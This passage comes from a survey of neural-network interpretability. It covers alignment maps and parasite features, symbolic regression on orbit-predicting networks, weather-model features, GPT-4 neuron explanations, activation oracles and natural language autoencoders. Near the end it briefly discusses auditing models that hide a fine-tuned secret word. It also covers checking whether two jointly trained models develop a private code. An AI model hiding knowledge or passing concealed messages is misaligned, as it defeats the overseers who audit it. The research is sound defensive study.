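The network trained on hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, accuracy on swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that B₁ and B₂ are no longer available there, but it was close to perfect in all three layers when the maps were reversible networks. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

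They did not succeed with every algorithm. For one that stores the first item and computes everything else at the end, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. A reversible network could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples, with over 99% accuracy on those same examples, but it could not do so on 1.28 million. The network was probably too small for the complicated map that the proof describes.

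The other main experiment used models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is Anna. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If we replace its value with the value from a sentence in which the person named first is the giver, the answer should change to Ben.

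Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all four sizes, and on models with random weights the accuracy on swaps reached 100%. The theorem assumes that the model can perform the task, so it doesn't cover these models. But the proof uses that assumption only for runs without a swap, in which φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the map has no effect. After a swap, the map can supply the answer, because a random transformer has different activations for different sentences. The map can extract the necessary information from these activations and then output ones that lead to the required name.

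This failure is the opposite of the one with the raw weights, which contain everything about the network but are too long to use. The algorithm here is short and clear, but it would fit a network with random weights equally well. It correctly describes a trained network's outputs on ordinary inputs, but only because the network performs the task, which we must already know. The algorithm alone doesn't help us predict what happens if a unit fails, because φ may spread each variable over the whole layer in a complicated way. We would also need φ, which may be no easier to understand than the network.

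### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. For example, a two-state automaton that tracks whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s goes through the states Even, Odd, Even, Even and Odd as it reads 1101. Over the same period, a rock warming in the sun goes through five slightly different physical states, r₀ to r₄. If we call r₀, r₂ and r₃ "Even" and r₁ and r₄ "Odd", the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program's structure. If they are right, we learn almost nothing about a brain from being told that it runs a certain program.

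Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires more than a match with one sequence of states. The mapping must also support counterfactuals, meaning that it must hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If the input had been 1100, the automaton would have ended in Even, but the rock would still have warmed up to r₄, which we labelled Odd. Chalmers also treats the state of a computation as a list of values. Each value must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the values do. A rock has no such arrangement of parts for most computations.

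Other philosophers questioned how much this achieves. Bishop (2002) argued in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. This may matter for theories of the mind, but a trace covers only what actually happened, and people want an interpretation of a network to cover other inputs too. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. This fits the finding that different algorithms can describe the same small network.

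Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals rules out the rock but not the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. An interchange intervention already tests a counterfactual (what the answer would have been if B₁ had been false), and these maps pass every such test. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

The requirement about parts is more useful. If each variable had to occupy its own set of units, the proof would fail, because it relies on φ being free to rearrange a whole layer. But the requirement would also exclude the rotated variables in the trained equality network, which most researchers would accept as genuine. If we allow rotations, the parts are directions in activation space instead of units, and we have to decide which other maps can define a part.

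Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements any algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map shows exactly how to control the network through the algorithm's variables. They add that many true claims of this kind explain very little. This leaves the problem of determining which alignments are explanatory.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most popular restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. These can't hold a table of answers, so the theorem's proof doesn't work for them. They also seem natural because the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer reversible network used as the map was nearly perfect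 from the start.

Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes networks store information linearly, which is an open question. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, the search will miss it. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such a variable in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences. These networks encode a symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern. Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a large pretrained language model, but a method that searches only for linearly stored variables would be unlikely to find one.

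A newer objection is that linear maps can also do some of the computing. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added unit g that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. Nothing in the model uses g. Another direction, n, makes the verb singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive.

The linear map with coordinates u = g and v = n − g makes gender appear to control the verb. Its inverse is g = u and n = v + u.

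| Run | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| Base with the source's u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Swapping only the gender coordinate makes the verb plural, because φ⁻¹ adds gender to number. The model itself never does this.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also create one. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a map under which the subject's gender strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural, although no competent model of English should work that way.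 The map was a rotation followed by a linear step on two coordinates.

A parasite feature can look more plausible than that result. When people add 38 and 25, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Researchers had proposed that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stores this carry as a variable. Rotations alone had failed to find the variable, but with the extra linear step, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions through which they could add or remove the carried ten. But erasing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition. The same kind of map could also make the presence of a carry change the sum by numbers other than ten.

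This evidence isn't conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component. Sutter and colleagues also don't formally define what makes two directions unrelated. Researchers had a similar dispute about an earlier type of illusion, in which one of the directions has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine variable may lie partly along such a direction, so finding one doesn't show that an alignment is false. Still, the experiment on gender and verbs is strong evidence that a high score with a linear map isn't enough.

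### Limiting the map's complexity

One could instead allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. Sutter and colleagues' results offer some support for this. For the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. The simplest map that works might therefore indicate how much of the algorithm the network itself carries out.

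The right limit is hard to choose. The same question came up with probes, because a complex probe may compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Researchers proposed penalising complex probes, measuring how many bits it takes to describe them, or testing whether they could also learn arbitrary labels, but they never settled on a standard. The effect of a limit also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 examples, the reversible network could fit the algorithm that stores the first item, but with 1.28 million the same network could not.

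One can also limit how much a map amplifies activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that never increase the length of a list of activations, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. The map in the gender example breaks this rule because φ⁻¹ turns (1, 1) into (1, 2). Rotations satisfy the rule because they preserve length, but they can also produce parasite features.

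### Testing the map on unseen inputs

The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, so another remedy is to test maps on inputs that were not used to find them. Sutter and colleagues had already kept their test sentences separate from their training sentences, and random models still reached 100%, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they tested with different names, no map worked for a random model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the reversible network was still perfect and the linear map was reasonably accurate.

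Geiger and colleagues consider generalisation the main difference between an explanatory alignment and a trivial one. People rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the two pairs, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. If a model has a variable that records whether a price lies within a given range, the variable should still work when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models behave on such variants.

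This is probably the most useful of the three remedies, because it tests what people want an interpretation for. But the random models passed on new sentences and failed on new names, so the result depends on how different the test inputs are. The test also doesn't show which map is right when both generalise, as the linear and non-linear maps for the trained model do. Parasite features are even harder to rule out this way. Sutter and colleagues measured theirs on held-out data, and these features should carry over to new sentences, because the model does distinguish masculine from feminine subjects and does have a direction that controls the verb, and the map adds only the connection between them.

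## Predictors of planetary orbits rewritten as a force law

An alignment map can only test an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. For a model of a physical system, scientists would rather have a method that finds the theory for them, ideally as a short equation. Planetary orbits are a good test for such methods because physicists already know the equation. Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

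F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Two teams trained networks to predict orbits and then looked for this law. One team found it, while the other found five different formulas, all of them wrong.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of values. It varies both the form of the formula and its numbers, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line. For example, given the values 1, 0.26 and 0.06 at distances 1, 2 and 4, symbolic regression could find the formula 1/distance², which fits them approximately.

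| Formula | Symbols | Values at 1, 2 and 4 | Value at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / r | 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 / (r × r) | 5 | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 2.17 − 1.38 × r + 0.213 × r × r | 11 | 1, 0.26, 0.06 | 4.8 |

The longest formula fits best, but it makes the value shoot up at distance 8. Most people would choose 1 / (r × r), which is nearly as accurate and much shorter. Programs for symbolic regression therefore reward accuracy and penalise length. Gradient descent can't do this search, because one form doesn't turn gradually into another. PySR, the program both teams used, keeps the formulas that score best and modifies them to get new candidates. With ten symbols there are 10^20 strings of length 20, so the search can easily miss the best formula.

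The resulting formula is a theory of W if the values are measurements of W, and a surrogate for a network if they are that network's outputs.

### A network with the laws of motion built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used NASA's data on the positions and velocities of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data cover January 1980 to January 2013 in 30-minute steps. The team trained a network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for validation. They did not give the network the bodies' masses.

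They used a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and every pair of bodies as a link. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) introduced an early version of the method. For each of the 465 pairs, the same small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and returns an interaction that serves as the force. The graph network then adds up the interactions on each body and divides the sum by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration.

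This design builds in a good deal of physics. Dividing force by mass to get acceleration is Newton's second law. The network also applies each interaction to both bodies in opposite directions, which is Newton's third law. Its inputs are displacements, so its predictions don't depend on where the solar system is. The team also rotated the training data at random to teach the network that the system's orientation doesn't matter, and put distances and forces on a logarithmic scale.

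The third law allows the network to find the masses. The Moon accelerates towards the Earth 81 times as much as the Earth accelerates towards the Moon. In the network, both accelerations come from the same interaction, so the Moon's adjustable number must be 1/81 of the Earth's. In general, the numbers must be proportional to the masses. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1, so the other numbers are masses in units of the Sun's mass.

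On average, the learned masses were off by 9.1%. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so the only evidence of that mass is the body's pull on others.

The team then applied symbolic regression to 500 of the network's interactions. PySR tried over 100 million formulas, and the best-scoring one was Newton's law, with a value of G close to the true one. When the team replaced the small neural network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%.

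The formula was also more accurate than the network it came from. Orbits simulated with the network drifted away from the real ones after several months. Orbits simulated with the formula and the new masses matched the three years of validation data as well as orbits calculated from Newton's law and the true masses.

So a network can contain, at least approximately, the part of Newton's theory that its designers leave out, which here was how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because they had built in the rest.

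### A transformer without the laws of motion

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, using Newton's laws but ignoring the gravity between planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, made each bin a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word.

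The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that always predicts the planet's current position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces instead of positions. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and on two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies, and ran symbolic regression on each, with the masses and the distance as possible inputs.

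| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance, although by Newton's law the force on a planet ten times as far away is a hundredth as strong. The values of these formulas also lie between 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses are.

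For comparison, the team used an "oracle", a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, which predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five samples, so the search can find the law if the predictions are good enough.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer was not given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so even someone who knew Newton's laws could not work out the force from the orbit alone. In principle, the two known forces for each test system supply the missing information, because if the force at distance r₁ is F₁, the force at r₂ is F₁ × (r₁/r₂)². But the transformer would have had to learn a separate constant for each system during fine-tuning.

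This objection does not explain all the results. In the test on our own solar system, the team scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and the orbits reveal both masses. The formula this time was m₁ / e^r, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

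### Planets, predictors and fine-tuned predictors

A formula from such an experiment could describe the planets, the model that predicts their positions, or the fine-tuned model that predicts forces. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly separates "model-directed" interpretation, which explains how a model arrives at its outputs, from "world-directed" interpretation, which concerns the system the model represents. He argues that we have no good reason to assume that a network's individual units and weights stand for individual parts of that system.

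A force law can describe a model exactly even if it is wrong about the planets. If a network outputs m₁ × m₂ / r, that formula is wrong as a theory of gravity, but it is a perfect γ for the network and correctly implies that the network's force only halves when the distance doubles. Similarly, the formulas for the clinical networks included relationships that the networks had learned from noise.

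Lemos and colleagues' formula, by contrast, is true of the planets but only approximately true of the network, as the drifting orbits show. They expect the formula to hold for whole galaxies, where the network would fail because the distances are unlike those in its training data. Statements about a learned simulator that are derived from Newton's law could be badly wrong. For example, the law implies that a planet's total energy stays constant along its orbit. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) tested simulators that approximated the motion of objects and found that the energy along a generated trajectory varied at least 7,500 times as much as along the true one.

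Vafa and colleagues' five formulas are wrong for the planets and probably don't describe the fine-tuned transformer well either. They say the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But according to their appendix, the five samples are random draws from the same test set, and the transformer is a single fixed function. A short formula that matched it on 1,000 random points would also match it on nearly all the others, so the search should have found much the same formula each time. It seems more likely that the transformer's forces follow no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r, Newton's law included, and that the search returned a different bad fit for each sample. Vafa and colleagues don't report how closely the formulas fit.

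The five formulas don't directly describe the original transformer, which never outputs a force. To connect the two, Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from a few examples. If the original transformer already worked with masses, positions and velocities, it should learn simple functions of them easily. They fine-tuned 100 copies, each on 100 values of one such function, and the copies often gave different outputs for orbits in similar states. This is good evidence that the original transformer is a poor starting point for learning mechanics, but only indirect evidence about what it computes when it predicts a position. The 2026 paper *From Observation to Insight* makes a stronger claim, citing the experiment as showing that models fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics.

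Language models are an extreme case because they can state Newton's law in words. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 an orbit with 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without telling them that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

### Looking for forces without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also destroy what it is meant to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the model's parameters. They fitted a linear probe to the activations, using the same probe weights at every time step, and report that symbolic regression on the probe's outputs recovers the inverse-square dependence on distance. Across their experiments, the probe's correlation with the true values exceeded 0.9 in some tests outside the training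 range, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

They also found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. These layers lost quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This could explain why three of Vafa and colleagues' formulas contain a mass but no distance.

The team's experiments on simulated gases are less convincing. In one, symbolic regression turned the probe into E ≈ 1.48 × P, where E is the internal energy and P the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure is one of the network's inputs, so the network only had to preserve that input. Fine-tuning did little harm in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.83 for the probe.

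Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the force, not that the network uses it to predict the next position.

### Ellipses or forces

Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. A network could predict a planet's positions by fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing along it, without computing any force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can either fit ellipses or compute forces, depending on what their designers build in.

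Liu and colleagues first criticise the bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the transformer starts with no information about which bins are close in space. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute forces. This conclusion seems hasty, because the same transformer predicts positions extremely well and so must represent them accurately in some form, perhaps a non-linear one.

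Their own transformers receive coordinates as ordinary numbers. The team added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up over a long prediction. They then varied how many past positions the transformer received and searched its activations with linear probes.

| Past positions | Best R² for the force | Best R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
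| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A short calculation shows why two positions lead to forces. In their data, G times the star's mass is 1 and the time step is 0.2. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1:

- The last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0).
- Continuing in a straight line at the same speed would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199).
- Its actual next position is (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.040 closer to the star in the first coordinate.
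- Dividing 0.040 by the square of the time step gives an acceleration of about 1, which is what Newton's law gives at distance 1.

A transformer that receives only two positions has to supply this correction, which is essentially the force, whereas one that receives 100 positions has another option. The lack of an alternative with two positions makes the R² of 0.999 less surprising, but it is also a reason to think that the transformer uses the force and doesn't merely store it.

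The remedy works partly because every star in these simulations has the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass, which can't be determined from two positions alone, so a transformer restricted to two positions could not have predicted the orbits in their data accurately.

The transformer with 100 positions predicted orbits better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, but it represented forces less accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based transformer would work in situations very different from its training data.

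For a single planet, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law are both true and give the same positions. Newton's law can therefore be behaviourally faithful to a transformer that fits ellipses, but not explanatorily faithful. A research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, reports a closer match for a simpler system, an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. According to the summary, transformers trained on an oscillator compute the matrix exponential, a method physicists also use.

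### Physical quantities in weather models

Nobody can write the weather as one short formula, so researchers who study AI weather models look for individual physical quantities inside them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made one of these models operational in February 2025, according to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026).

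One method uses the model's decoder, the part that turns the final activations into a forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) applied the decoders of three models to the activations of earlier layers. Even the output of the encoder, the part that reads in the current weather, decoded to a rough first forecast instead of a copy of the input.

Another method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. MacMillan and Ouellette did this for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), and found features that follow tropical cyclones and the seasons.

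In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tested whether such features affect the forecast. They labelled each feature by the weather in which it is active, then changed features during forecasts of seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly. When they reduced a feature associated with convection to its normal level for days without storms, the predicted drop in the storms' central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa). For a feature associated with rotation near the surface, the median was 3.0 hPa. The effect was less than 0.1 hPa for unrelated features that are active equally often.

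GraphCast tends to make such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. With the best setting for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but finding that setting requires knowing the storm's actual pressure in advance. When they chose each storm's setting using only the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. The rotation feature did better, at 2.5 hPa, but simply adding the average error of the other storms to the forecast gave 2.3 hPa. The features clearly influence the storms in the model, but a forecaster would gain little from adjusting them.

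Another feature has no meteorological meaning. It stays active at the same points of GraphCast's computational grid even when Gu and Last rotate the weather around the globe. Removing it raised the error of a standard two-day pressure-height forecast by 19%. A description of GraphCast only in terms of convection, rotation and other physical quantities would omit this feature, although the model's accuracy depends on it.

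All these errors are measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. GraphCast was trained on the same data. For the seven storms, the lowest pressure in ERA5 is more than 40 hPa higher than in the best measurements, so even a forecast that matched ERA5 would make the storms far too weak.

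## Neurons described in English

Gu and Last could label GraphCast's features "convection" or "rotation" because meteorologists already had words for them. Researchers similarly describe the parts of language models, using an English phrase or sentence for each. Almost anyone can read such a description, but English has no fixed rules of inference, so it is often unclear what follows from it. In the best-known attempt to describe a large network this way, researchers needed a second language model to infer what followed from each description.

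### Scoring a sentence by its predictions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write explanations for 307,200 units, or neurons, in an older OpenAI language model, GPT-2 XL. There are 6,400 of these neurons in each of its 48 layers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure for each neuron:

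1. Run GPT-2 on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and ask it for a short explanation.
3. In a separate run, give GPT-4 only the explanation and some unseen text, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, which is the explanation's score.

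A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly as the activations do, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all double the actual activations would still score 1. In an example from the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 explained a fifth-layer neuron as responding to citations, and the neuron's actual activations confirmed this.

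Most explanations scored much lower. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons, only a fraction of a percent, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these are not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones.

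A low score can mean that the sentence is wrong, that the neuron's behavior is too complex to describe in one sentence, or that the reader misunderstood the sentence. The next table uses invented activations to illustrate the last case. The sentence is "months, specifically spring months". Reader A takes it to mean all months, and Reader B takes it to mean only those in spring.

| Token | Actual activation | Reader A predicts | Reader B predicts |
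|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| May | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| October | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| December | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Easter | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.17** | **0.85** |

The same sentence about a neuron would count as a typical failure with one reader and as one of the best explanations with the other.

### The reader's share of the score

A second description γ must yield the same predictions as the model. Everyone who knows algebra gets the same value from a formula, but a reader has to interpret an English sentence to predict activations from it. The score therefore measures the sentence and the reader together. If we count everything needed to get the predictions as part of γ, γ includes the reader, GPT-4, which is far harder to understand than one neuron of GPT-2.

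The ambiguity in the invented example is common in real explanations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) quote the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. People can ask each other what they meant, but Bills and colleagues' method has no such step. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, because readers would need training anyway to understand English restricted enough to be precise.

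Lee and colleagues provide some evidence of how scores change with a different reader. They could not get the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 to predict activations. For neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original study, new explanations by GPT-4 averaged only 0.23. This isn't a clean test of the reader, because the sentences also changed and neurons selected for high scores tend to score lower when measured again. A clean test would give the same sentences to several readers.

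Five members of the team also rated explanations for neurons from this group, after looking at the neurons' activations. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.4 out of 5. So people can find an explanation convincing even if a language model can't predict much from it.

### When the neuron fires and what it causes

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations more strictly. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires (has an activation above zero) on everything the explanation describes and nothing else.

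For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that it covers, and the team put these into test sentences. The team also searched a large collection of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. For instance, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

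Explanations with such high error rates can score so highly partly because Bills and colleagues computed each score from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if "2001" occurs in the sample. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. So the explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of it is false.

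The stricter test is also somewhat unfair, because it counts even the weakest activation as firing, whereas correlation depends mostly on strong activations. OpenAI claims only that a score of 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". But anyone who wants to derive a general statement from "this neuron responds to days of the week" needs the explanation to hold for every day of the week.

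Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test what the neurons cause. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they also changed groups of neurons.

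On most tasks, the groups of neurons with the best-scoring explanations for a concept changed the output as predicted about as often as random groups of the same size. The explanations did somewhat better than chance only for numbers. Choosing neurons directly by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So GPT-2 had neurons that carried these concepts, but the explanations were poor at identifying them.

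Bills and colleagues at OpenAI point out that their method describes only which inputs activate a neuron. In their example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. Still, most people who read that a neuron represents numbers would expect that neuron to affect how the model works with numbers.

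### Asking questions about activations

Newer systems describe a whole list of activations at once, which avoids the problem that many concepts are spread over hundreds of neurons. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. It receives an English question with activations in place of some of the words, and answers in English.

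Researchers test activation oracles on questions whose answers they already know. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) used models that had learned a secret word through fine-tuning but never wrote it. The oracle had to find the word, and the researchers compared five ways of estimating how far to trust its answer. When the oracle answered freely, the best-calibrated estimate was how often its answers agreed across 20 tries. If an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better.

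How often oracles give false answers depends so much on the question that it is hard to give a single rate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up story about memorable brand names. In an informal check in *Activation Oracles*, a model gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle judged from the activations whether the model was confident in each detail. It flagged three, two of which were false, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

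Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions and consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor tries to recover the activations from this text alone. Both models first learn from summaries written by another language model. They then train together, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activations.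 After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This looks like a much better test than a correlation over ten excerpts, because the text must carry enough information to rebuild hundreds or thousands of numbers. But the model that reads the text is now trained together with the model that writes it, so the two could develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reading model seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

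They also edited texts to test whether the texts describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

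Yet most of the individual claims in such texts may be false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. After reading only the verbalizer's text, a separate language model had to identify properties of the original passage, such as topic or tense, and pick the passage's true continuation out of ten. Another judge compared each claim in the text with the passage.

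| Model | Properties identified | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A text can be this inaccurate and still useful because its errors are usually about details. One passage gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The verbalizer correctly indicated that the passage was about a person's real name, but produced several invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

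The last column may overstate the errors somewhat, because a claim that the passage doesn't support could still describe something the model inferred from it. Nobody can check that against the passage. But an invented name that contradicts the passage is hard to explain as an inference.

The two teams disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues used the same recipe to train autoencoders for three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The teams used different models and judges, so both results could be right. Better reconstruction did not make the text more truthful in either case.

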